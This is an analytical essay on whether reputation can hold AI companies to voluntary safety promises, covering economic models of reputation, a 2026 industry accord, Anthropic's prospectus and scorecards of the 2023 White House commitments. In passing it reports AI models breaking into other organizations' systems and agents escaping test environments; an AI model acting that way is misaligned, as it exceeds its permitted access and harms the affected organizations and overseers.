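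Even then, the seller cheats if competition has pushed its price down to its costs, because future sales at that price bring no profit. Sellers keep their word only if the present value of their continuing profit exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the part of the price above cost to "protection money" that customers pay for honest dealing.

They also explain some spending that looks wasteful, such as luxurious carpet cut to fit one particular store. The store cannot recover that money if it cheats and its customers leave, so the carpet works like a deposit. An AI company's brand works the same way. Its computer chips are a weaker deposit because the company could rent them to someone else.

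An AI company that loses money today can still have a large *L* if it expects trust to bring profits later. The bigger danger to *L* is that rival AI models become interchangeable and their prices fall to cost, which would benefit customers but leave each company with less future profit to lose.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how much extra profit a seller needs to stay honest. In his model, a seller can cheat by cutting quality, charging the old price for one period and then leaving the market. To make honesty at least as profitable, the price must exceed the cost of good quality by the interest rate times the cost that cheating saves. If cheating saves $100 million and the interest rate is 10%, the seller needs an extra $10 million a year. A seller who cheats gives up that yearly income, which is worth $100 million today, the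 same amount that cheating saves.

Shapiro then considered cheating that buyers may fail to detect even after purchase, such as cheating on a product's safety features. If buyers observe true quality only with probability *p*, the seller needs its original margin divided by *p*. With *p* at 5%, the $10 million becomes $200 million a year, the same figure as in the worked example.

Slow detection has a similar effect. At an interest rate of 10%, the margin has to rise from 10% of the saving to about 33% if buyers learn of a cut in quality after three periods instead of one. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro 1982) concludes more generally that reputation works only imperfectly because buyers reward good quality with a lag. Sellers who choose their quality once and for all choose a lower level than they would provide to fully informed buyers. Reputation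 can therefore lead a firm to provide some safety, but not enough.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), the published version of the 1980 paper, also covers minimum quality standards. A higher legal minimum lowers the margin that honest sellers need, because a cheat cannot cut quality as far. If a statute required basic safety tests, an AI company would save less by breaking a promise to go beyond them, so a smaller reputational penalty would deter it.

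### When a promise is only cheap talk

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers can expect honesty because they know what the seller would lose by cheating. The public usually cannot work out what an AI company would lose, so it has to judge from what the company says. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gains or loses only through how listeners respond to it. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) applies the idea to hiring. Every applicant wants a higher wage, so if claiming high ability were enough to get one, every applicant would claim it. The employer would learn nothing from the claim and would offer everyone the same wage.

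AI companies that promise to be careful are in much the same position as those applicants. Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to give the public and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A careless company wants that confidence as much as a careful one does, so the public and customers cannot tell them apart by a signature alone.

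Talk can convey some information when the two sides' interests partly agree. In Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then acts. In their main case, the sender wants the receiver to go somewhat further than the receiver would choose. The sender can credibly report at most the range in which the truth lies, and the ranges get wider as interests diverge.

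For example, suppose a company knows how safe its AI model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely beforehand. Users want to rely on the model exactly as much as its score warrants, and the company always wants them to rely on it 10 points more. Under the usual simple assumptions about payoffs, the company can believably tell users only whether the score is above or below 30. If it wanted 25 points more reliance, nothing it said about the score would be believable.

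Some actions are more informative because they hurt a bad company more than a good one. Sobel gives the example of a warranty, which is cheap for a manufacturer whose products rarely break. An AI company could do something similar by giving an outside team full records and the right to publish findings, which a careful company would have less reason to fear than a careless one.

Hiring an auditor does not separate companies in this way if they can choose an easy audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her reading of the accord is correct.

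A promise stops being cheap talk once breaking it would hurt the company enough. A company that plans to cheat has a reason not to promise if people expect to catch a breach and would punish it, but it can sign freely if they don't expect to catch one.

### When one company's breach costs the others

Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models how a group gets a good or bad reputation. In a 1993 working-paper version, he explains that group reputation matters because outsiders see individual conduct imperfectly. If they saw all of it, they would judge each member by its own record, but members have a reason to protect the group's reputation only if outsiders see some of their conduct.

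Some members of Tirole's group always behave honestly, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who do whatever benefits them most. In an invented example, 20% are honest, 20% are cheats and 60% are opportunists, and outsiders catch 30% of the members who cheat. While the opportunists behave well, about 85% of members with clean records are trustworthy. If the opportunists start to cheat, that share drops to about 26%, because most members with clean records are now cheats who haven't been caught. Good behavior then earns little trust, so the opportunists have even less reason to return to it.

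Either state can sustain itself, and a temporary shock can push the group from the good state into the bad one. In Tirole's example, members who cheated once have bad records, so they are better off continuing to cheat. Newcomers are distrusted because earlier members cheated, so they cheat too. A brief crackdown does not restore trust, because the suspicion outlasts it. Tirole presented this persistence as an example and did not prove it in general.

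The leading AI companies are few and famous, so their customers can tell them apart much better than outsiders can in Tirole's model. Whether a breach hurts rivals also depends on how disappointed customers react. If they switch to a rival, the company that broke its promise bears the whole loss, and the rival has a motive to expose it. If they decide that no AI company is trustworthy, honest companies also lose business over a breach they did not commit. This general distrust is more likely when outsiders can hardly check a promise, such as one to guard unreleased model weights, because an honest company cannot easily prove that it is different.

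Groups can protect a shared reputation by expelling members. Tirole's example is a carmaker, whose customers don't know who built their car but can rely on the company to dismiss careless workers. The six signatories of the accord have no arrangement for expelling a member.

### Where the model may fail for AI companies

Reputation makes a company keep a promise only if the promise is specific enough to break, outsiders are likely to learn of a breach, people whose trust the company needs care about it, the company would lose more than it gains by breaking the promise, and it expects to last long enough to bear the loss. Each of these conditions can fail for AI companies.

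Reputation can do little to enforce a vague promise, such as the one to work "toward" sharing information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recommends that future commitments be clearly defined and open to public verification. A company can also avoid breaking a specific promise by changing it first. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an analysis of AI governance, notes that AI companies revise their commitments unilaterally. A company may lose some trust if people notice the revision, but probably less than if it had broken the promise outright.

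Some broken promises are much more likely to be exposed than others. A company with a limited safety budget therefore has a reason to spend it on promises whose fulfillment outsiders can easily check, such as publishing reports, and to neglect those they can't, such as securing its model weights, even if the neglected ones matter more.

The relevant audience differs by company, but customers are poorly suited to enforcing safety promises. In Klein and Leffler's model, a shoddy product harms its buyer, who therefore has a reason to go elsewhere. If an AI company skips promised tests of whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, its customers get a product that works just as well and perhaps arrives sooner. The people in danger may never have bought anything from the company. Customers punish such a breach only if they care about strangers or take it as a sign that the company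 will be careless with them too.

Many businesses adjust another company's AI model and build products on it, which can also make it unclear who is to blame for an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes this kind of supply chain and assumes that the original developer suffers no direct reputational loss from accidents, because it does not fully control what the other firms do. This assumption is probably too strong for a developer as well known as OpenAI. In the same analysis, the firms that use the model are willing to pay its developer for extra safety training because accidents cost them money. Commercial pressure for safety can therefore exist even where *L* is zero, but it covers only the harms that those firms expect to pay for.

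Competition can make the gain from a breach larger than the loss. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how developers face market incentives to weaken their safety standards after a competitor does. The first breach may also lower the loss *L* for the rest, since a company looks less bad for dropping a safeguard that a rival has already dropped.

The last condition is that nobody is sure when the seller will make its final sale. Klein and Leffler show that if buyers and seller both know the date, no price premium will keep the seller honest in that period, because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and pay only for minimum quality at the end. The seller then has no future premium to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An AI company may be near a last period of this kind if it is close to bankruptcy, or if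 its leaders believe that the first firm to build a far more capable system will no longer depend on its customers' goodwill.

Reputation may not prevent a catastrophe, because the harm can occur before anyone has lost trust in the company. Suppose that skipping a safeguard saves the company $100 million and creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that costs society $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, ten times the saving. But if outsiders learn of the breach only when the accident happens, the company's expected loss is a thousandth of the $2 billion it stands to lose, or $2 million, so it skips the safeguard.

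The company in this example can lose only what its reputation is worth, however much damage it does to others. Most companies that take the gamble will get away with it, and their managers could conclude that the safeguard was unnecessary. Reputation works best against failures that are frequent, visible and small enough to survive, because people can learn from each one, but the failures that worry AI safety researchers most are rare and may be irreversible.

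### Why an honest company can look worse than a silent one

The discussion so far has assumed that exposure comes from outside the company, but much of what the public learns about AI failures comes from the companies that had them, which creates a disclosure problem. Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents in a year. One searches its records thoroughly, finds eight and publishes them. The other barely looks, finds two and publishes neither. The first company has raised its own *p* by searching and publishing, and a newspaper reader who sees eight incidents against none trusts the second company more.

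Anthropic took this risk in 2026 when it disclosed its four cases of unauthorized access. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic had more such cases than a rival that disclosed none, because they do not know how hard the rival looked for them.

In theory, people can respond by treating silence as bad news. Sobel credits this idea to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in whose models senders can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. Suppose four companies have had 1, 3, 7 and 9 incidents, and each knows its own number and can prove it. If none of them publishes, people assume the average, which is 5. The companies with 1 and 3 incidents look better by publishing, so they do. People now know that a silent company has either 7 or 9, for an average of 8, so the company with 7 gains by publishing too. That leaves only the company with 9, and people can infer its number even if it stays silent.

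This chain breaks if some companies have never searched their records for incidents. Suppose there are four more companies like this, averaging 5 incidents each, and outsiders cannot tell them from companies that are hiding something. If the companies with 7 and 9 incidents stay silent, the six silent companies average 6. Both hiders look better than they would if they published, so they stay silent. AI companies mostly decide for themselves how hard to search for failures, so ignorance is usually a believable explanation for silence.

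The reply also needs evidence that a company cannot easily fake. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of models, with those in which senders can withhold information but not lie at one end and cheap-talk models, in which they can lie freely, at the other. AI companies' announcements fall somewhere between them. A full set of transcripts is hard to fabricate, but a company can easily say that a review found nothing serious, and outsiders would find that hard to check.

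Even honest, well-informed companies may stay silent if their audiences disagree about what counts as good news. Sobel notes that full disclosure depends on the sender and receiver of information ranking quality the same way. A test showing that an AI model is unusually good at hacking might alarm officials but attract investors, so if a company keeps the result private, outsiders cannot clearly read its silence as a sign of either strength or weakness.

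Publishing can also be harmful in itself, for instance when details of a security flaw would help attackers. One company's openness may then discourage others from publishing. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that, under some conditions, senders who lose by disclosing verifiable information reveal less when others reveal more, while senders who lose by concealing or falsifying information reveal more. When companies have evidence on a shared question, such as how often AI agents break out of test environments, this is a reason to make hiding failures more damaging to them as well as making disclosure less damaging.

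Companies could reduce the problem by publishing the number of incidents they found together with the number of transcripts they searched, the method they used and the share of known test cases it caught. Customers could then tell a company with few failures from one that had hardly looked, provided that its rivals published the same figures.

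## Why companies sign and comply: evidence on motives

Reputation can hold an AI company to its word only if the people it depends on can reward or penalize it. Officials can regulate, customers and investors can move their money, staff can leave, and the public can put pressure on all of them. Most of the evidence about these groups dates from 2026. Much of it concerns Anthropic, which in October filed a prospectus for a public share sale that had to describe what could hurt its business.

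### Officials who might regulate

Officials can make the strongest threat, because they can replace a voluntary promise with a binding rule. They can also stop a product, as in June 2026, when they used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model.

AI companies work hard to influence federal AI policy. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks persuaded the White House to shelve a planned executive order on AI in May 2026. The order would have created some oversight of powerful new models without a formal licensing regime, and OpenAI supported it. Trump said he feared weakening America's lead in AI. Both accounts can be true, since Semafor's sources say the lobbying swayed the officials who most wanted AI to move fast.

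The episode is good evidence that some AI companies will fight even modest rules. It is weaker evidence that officials can make a company keep a promise, because the companies changed the officials' plans.

### Government and business customers

In the clearest case of a customer punishing an AI company over safety, the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to drop a safeguard. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a national security risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district judge largely sided with the company in August, a divided appeals panel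 upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A rival could reasonably respond by promising less. The customer in this dispute wanted fewer limits, and concern for reputation pushes a company toward safety only if the relevant audience wants safety.

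Business customers could impose a heavy penalty if they chose to. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), which describes a draft leaked in September. Many of the largest clients had no long-term contract and could cut or stop their spending.

There is little sign that customers leave over safety. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into other organizations' systems, yet its revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that growth slow for the company, but he blames unpopular models, a strong competing model from OpenAI and complaints about how one Claude model retains data. Some customers may have left over the break-ins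 without saying so, but too few to stop the company from growing very fast.

### Investors and Anthropic's prospectus

Investors can refuse to buy shares or demand a lower price. Their opinion matters a lot to Anthropic, which could be worth more than $2 trillion after the sale, according to Reuters.

According to Basu, the draft of Anthropic's IPO filing that Reuters saw warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the version made public on October 26 kept those words. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's section on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. The length is weak evidence of the company's motives, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later sue over something they were not told.

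The commercial admissions are more informative. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. A company in that position has to keep releasing new models. For example, Reuters reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September to counter OpenAI's momentum from GPT-6 Astra, although Amodei had called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

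People who buy the shares will have little say over any of this, because they can sell but cannot vote the managers out. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share will give the company's founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust with no financial stake, set up to keep the company to its public purpose, generally elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also under no immediate pressure to please outside shareholders, because by Mowshowitz's figures it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. That may change, since he puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

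Investors may also prefer less caution. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. But investors might also want more caution. An analyst named Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, explains that as AI models gain access to real systems, their failures can cost shareholders money through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. Both views are forecasts, and they suggest that investors will mind failures that cost the company money more than a skipped test that harms nobody for years.

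OpenAI came closer to giving something up when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors that week.

### Skilled staff

An AI company's researchers can take their knowledge to a competitor or start one. Reuters notes that people who left OpenAI after disagreements over governance and AI safety founded Anthropic, and the two companies now compete for customers, talent and influence in Washington. Losing those researchers may have hurt OpenAI more than any fine a regulator was likely to impose.

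But this is a single case from 2021, before companies had made any of the commitments to the government, and the quarrel was about the company's direction. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's executives reportedly ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity for months. Anthropic plans to give employees a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz thinks this would let founders and employees together overrule the trust. The shares would give staff formal power, which they could use to defend a safety promise or to protect the value of their own shares.

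### The public

*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center report, which found that 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

Neither figure measures trust in the companies or shows that people know what the companies have promised. The second can support opposite conclusions. A company could argue that the industry should police itself because Americans doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. Liu doubts that voluntary rules can reassure people, because under them the government acts as the companies' partner and adviser rather than an enforcer.

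Public anger has moved AI companies on at least one subject, data center construction. In August 2026 Zuckerberg announced a $1 billion fund for communities that host data centers, and OpenAI promised in an open letter to the governor of Texas to be a partner in "responsible AI infrastructure development", according to Semafor's *US tech leaders stage data center charm offensive* (2026). This doesn't show that the companies respond to pressure about safety, because opponents of a data center know where it will be built and can fight its permits, while people worried about a model's safety tests have no comparable way to put pressure on the company.

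Public worry played some part in the 2026 accord. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump called the White House meeting to address Americans' fears about AI, at a time when data centers faced opposition from voters of both parties.

### Who signed, who stayed out, and what they said

The table compares the accord's six signatories with Microsoft and Amazon. Its entries for the 2026 testing agreements and the federal review are based on bloggers' accounts.

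| Company | 2023 commitments | Testing agreement with the Commerce Department | Review under Order 14409 | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2024 | Taking part | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2024 | Taking part | Signed |
| Google | Yes | 2026 | Taking part | Signed |
| Meta | Yes | None reported | Taking part | Signed |
| Nvidia | Yes | None reported | Not reported | Signed |
| SpaceXAI | No | 2026 | Not reported | Signed |
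| Microsoft | Yes | 2026 | Saw the framework | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Yes | None reported | Not reported | Did not sign |

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have explained publicly why it did not sign. Microsoft had agreed to government testing only four months earlier, so it cannot object to voluntary scrutiny as such. Both companies resell other developers' models as well as building their own, so they might have thought the accord was meant for others, but Nvidia signed even though it mostly sells chips. Haste may also have been a reason, since Zuckerberg's draft went from a dinner conversation to a signing ceremony in about a week, and a careful company might want longer before promising a new board committee. Still, both had two more months before December 3, when the White House set deadlines for the same six companies.

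The signatories talked mostly about trust and what might come next. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "safety is how trust is earned". Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers, so it gains when the public trusts the industry as a whole. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, and Zuckerberg described it as one "that the whole industry could come to" (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Amodei told reporters that the technology "has very real risks". OpenAI's reasons are harder to find. Greg Brockman signed for the company while Altman spent the day presenting new products, and Basu's account of the event quotes nobody from OpenAI on why it joined.

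These statements are weak evidence of motive, because a company that wanted only to head off a law would also talk about trust. The companies' actions earlier in the year are more useful evidence. In May, Musk and Zuckerberg helped stop an order on AI oversight that OpenAI supported, and in September their companies and OpenAI all signed the same accord. Companies that disagreed about regulation could all accept a text without penalties.

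### Telling the motives apart

A company may sign to protect its reputation, prevent stricter laws, help write later rules, win federal contracts, or get credit for something it would do anyway. It can have all of these motives at once, but they lead to different behavior.

| Motive | Evidence for it so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting reputation | Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company, which the accord does not require | Companies neglect even the promises that outsiders can easily check |
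| Forestalling stricter law | Musk and Zuckerberg fought the May order, then signed an accord without penalties | Companies keep up the work after the threat of a law has passed |
| Helping to write later rules | Zuckerberg drafted the accord | Companies oppose a bill that copies its text |
| Winning federal contracts | Federal approval also helps companies sell to others, Liu argues | Companies keep to their limits when it costs them federal business |
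| Promising what they would do anyway | Several of the measures existed before the accord | Signatories adopt measures that similar companies outside the accord do not |

The idea that companies sign to win federal contracts looks weak for two of the most important companies. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and weapons when the government was threatening its federal business, so winning contracts cannot have been its overriding aim. It may have signed partly to mend relations with an administration it was fighting in court. Microsoft sells heavily to federal agencies but still stayed out of the accord.

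Companies' attempts to forestall laws are well documented, but that motive doesn't explain everything they have done. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, the threat of federal regulation receded. A company that cared only about that threat could have dropped its voluntary work, but Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with the government's testers. This evidence is imperfect because states were filling the gap. California passed a law on frontier AI the same year, so companies still had some reason to look responsible.

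Reputation and fear of regulation are hard to separate as motives because a company can lose the trust of officials as well as that of customers and staff. The best test would be a breach that angers customers or staff when no legislature is likely to act. If the company then corrected its conduct, reputation would be the better explanation. Fear of regulation would be the better explanation if companies reacted only when a bill was advancing, and their promises would then weaken whenever lawmakers lost interest.

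The December deadlines could help show how much the accord changes. Suppose all six signatories have hired an external auditor by February 2027. If Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, have also hired one, the signatories would probably have done so without the accord. If neither has, the accord probably made a difference. The comparison would be rough, because there are only two non-signatories and either could copy its rivals to avoid looking careless. It would also require the companies to reveal whether they have an auditor.

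Some managers may also keep safety promises because they believe in them. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who believes that has reason to test models whether or not anyone is watching. From outside, conviction looks much like concern for reputation, but a company that cares only about its reputation would drop a safeguard if it became expensive and nobody would notice its absence.

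### The case for voluntary promises

Defenders of voluntary promises mainly argue that the realistic alternative is often no rule at all, an argument that doesn't depend on companies having pure motives. Liu gives the example of the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require risk reviews before companies deploy AI in areas such as hiring and housing. Senator Ed Markey introduced it in 2024 and again in December 2025, and by September 2026 it had not reached a floor vote. AI also changes so fast that a statute can be out of date before it leaves committee, while companies and officials can revise a voluntary framework in weeks.

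The accord came together in about a week partly because it left out the penalties, definitions and standards that people would have argued over.

Voluntary rules also let officials try out an idea before making it law. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review published a year after the 2023 commitments, reports that several people valued them as prototypes of later policies. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice president of public policy, said the commitments had served as a foundation for work with policymakers and governments around the world. He was praising an arrangement that did not hold his own company accountable to anyone, but some voluntary rules have led to binding ones. The federal standards laboratory published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014, and in 2017 the White House required federal agencies to use it.

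Liu contrasts that success with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code the Obama administration published in 2012 and said it would work with Congress to turn into law. When officials drafted a bill in 2015, industry called it a barrier to innovation, and consumer groups objected to its loopholes and to its overriding stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored it. Voluntary rules meant to lead to a law can therefore take its place for years.

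A trial is also of little use to lawmakers who cannot see the results. The White House has not published the framework for reviewing frontier models, and the auditors under the accord report to company boards. If Congress wanted to write an auditing law in 2028, it might know that six companies had hired auditors, but not what the auditors found or which methods worked.

Critics object most to companies helping to write the standards by which others will judge them. Zuckerberg drafted the accord, developers reportedly helped set the threshold for federal review, and each signatory may end up writing its own minimum standards for January. Involving the companies is reasonable because they know their systems better than officials do and, as Liu points out, companies that help write a rule are less likely to fight it.

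That reason supports asking companies which tests are feasible and what the results mean, but not letting them decide what counts as a pass, since every developer gains from a standard its own models already meet. Even some people who accept voluntary testing as a start want someone else to make that decision eventually. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that the world could not rely on voluntary testing indefinitely and would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

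## Scorecards of whether companies kept their promises

No official was responsible for judging whether companies kept the 2023 commitments, so journalists, academics and nonprofits did it. A year after the first signing, Transformer reported that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who ran the tracker AI Lab Watch, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. OpenAI's bounty program at the time excluded flaws in its models. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether a model could copy itself, a risk named in the commitments. Meta responded that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that even when companies said they had red-teamed a model, outsiders did not know what the companies had tested for or found.

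These were informed opinions, but readers could not tell whether the critics held every company to the same standard. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 signatories against one published rubric. The average company earned slightly more than half the points.

### How eight commitments became 480 scores

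Wang and colleagues divided the White House text into 30 indicators, two to seven per commitment, each a verbatim excerpt. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for 480 scores in total. A company gets one point if its public documents show that it did what the excerpt describes, and zero otherwise.

Only material a company had deliberately published by December 31, 2024, counted as evidence. This included blog posts, technical reports, usage policies and the terms of bounty programs, but not leaks, news stories or outside analyses. The researchers thought this was fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They first read the main documents for each company. Then they ran a standard query for every company and indicator through the AI search service Perplexity and checked the pages it returned.

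For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. This fits the version that eight companies signed in September 2023. By then the White House had changed the scope from models more powerful than the industry's best to those more powerful than the signer's own best.

Two of the researchers scored every pair separately, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, and all four researchers discussed the other 117. The researchers call 75.6% substantial agreement, which is a little generous. There were only two possible scores and about half the pairs earned a point, so two people scoring at random would agree about half the time. The actual rate was roughly midway between that and perfect agreement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the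 commitments. They also published the reason for every score, so a company can dispute a specific one.

### What one point means

The sixth commitment, to publish reports on new models, has seven indicators. A company earns a point on one of them if it reports the results of the adversarial testing it used to decide that a model was fit for release. Anthropic earned the point because an addendum on Claude 3.5 gives results from red-teaming. Amazon did not, because its report on the Nova models describes red-teaming by people and by software, inside and outside the company, but leaves out what the testers found. Five of the 16 companies earned this point, which is worth 3.3 percentage points of the total.

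A company would earn the point for publishing an embarrassing result, but not for thorough testing about which it published nothing. Adobe, for example, red-teams its Firefly image generator internally, but it scored zero for internal red-teaming because its documents do not make clear which risks the testing covers.

The rubric can also be lenient, because Wang and colleagues credited steps toward a commitment even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

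The rubric is arguably too strict on bounties. Under the White House text, a company could either set up a bounty, contest or prize for finding flaws in AI systems or add those systems to an existing bounty program. The researchers scored each route as a separate indicator, so a company that took only one got 50% for a promise it had arguably kept in full. Eight companies took at least one route. If one route were enough for full marks, the average score for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50%.

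But a point here is weak evidence that a program is good. Transformer had reported that the programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. All three still earned at least one of the two points, and Microsoft earned both. Some may have widened their programs in the months between that report and the scoring, but the rubric did not require programs to cover jailbreaks.

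### The results

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The table gives the averages for each commitment.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
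| Label AI audio and images | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Publish reports on new models | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-team new models | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Help with large problems | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |

Labeling scored high partly because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got all four points. The companies that do make such models averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute. Scale AI got five points, more than two fifths of its total, from these two rules.

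Every indicator counts equally, so the commitment on public reports counts three and a half times as much as the one on bounties. If the eight commitments counted equally instead, the overall average would fall to 49% and Microsoft would rank above Google.

Early signers scored higher on average. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. These are nearly the same finding, because the Forum members are the July signers without Inflection. Inflection scored only 36.7%, below the September average, so signing early probably did little by itself. The researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. That seems right, since the White House wrote them with companies like OpenAI and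 Google in mind.

The published figures are inconsistent. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues give an overall average of 52% and an average of 17% for the security of model weights, with 11 companies at zero. The body of the published paper gives 53.3% and 22.9%, which match the individual scores. The whole difference on weight security comes from Palantir. The score tables give it all three points, which would make it the best of the 16 companies, while the text lists it among those with none. Scoring Palantir at zero gives an average of 16.7% and 11 companies with no points, while scoring it at three gives 22.9% and ten companies. One version of the text also puts Anthropic and Microsoft level with OpenAI at 83.3%. Weight security ranks last on any of these figures, but a difference of a point or two between companies means very little.

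### Silence, breach and cause

Only the sixth commitment obliged companies to publish anything, so a company can score zero on the other 23 indicators without breaking a promise. A company that does everything on the list but documents only half of it gets the same 50% as one that does half and documents all of that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think the test is fair, because the companies made their promises in public and the White House said the promises would build public trust. They add that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal their weights.

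That is a good argument for more disclosure, but a low score still isn't evidence of a breach, especially on model weights. The commitment covers unreleased weights, and some of the flagship models, including Llama 3.3, were already free to download. Meta's zero on weight security is therefore almost no evidence of how it guards its unreleased models.

High scores need the same caution, because a company with a large policy staff can produce a document for every indicator, and the researchers accepted the claims in those documents without checking them. They did reject some of the companies' conclusions. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce got no point for its bounty program because it didn't say that the program covered AI systems.

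The scores cannot show that the commitments caused any of the conduct. Nobody applied the rubric to companies that had not signed, such as xAI, or to the signatories as they were before July 2023. Companies also earn some points for things they would do anyway. All 16 published their models' capabilities, for example, which is also how they advertise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it without the promise. Anthropic comes closest, with a web page that matches its actions to each commitment, though the company itself decides what counts.

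Under the 2026 accord, this method would have little public evidence to score. A company could meet all five deadlines and still score one out of five if it published only its roadmap, which is all it promised to announce.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, is the best-known scorecard still published regularly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

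Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, and xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 points short of a C+, though its grade is listed as a C+ in one passage of the index.

These grades cover more than whether companies kept their promises. One indicator concerns the pledges that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but none is specifically about the 2023 commitments to the White House. The panel also considered evidence that a company cannot improve by writing a better document, such as safety test scores and incident records. Reviewers failed xAI on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors.

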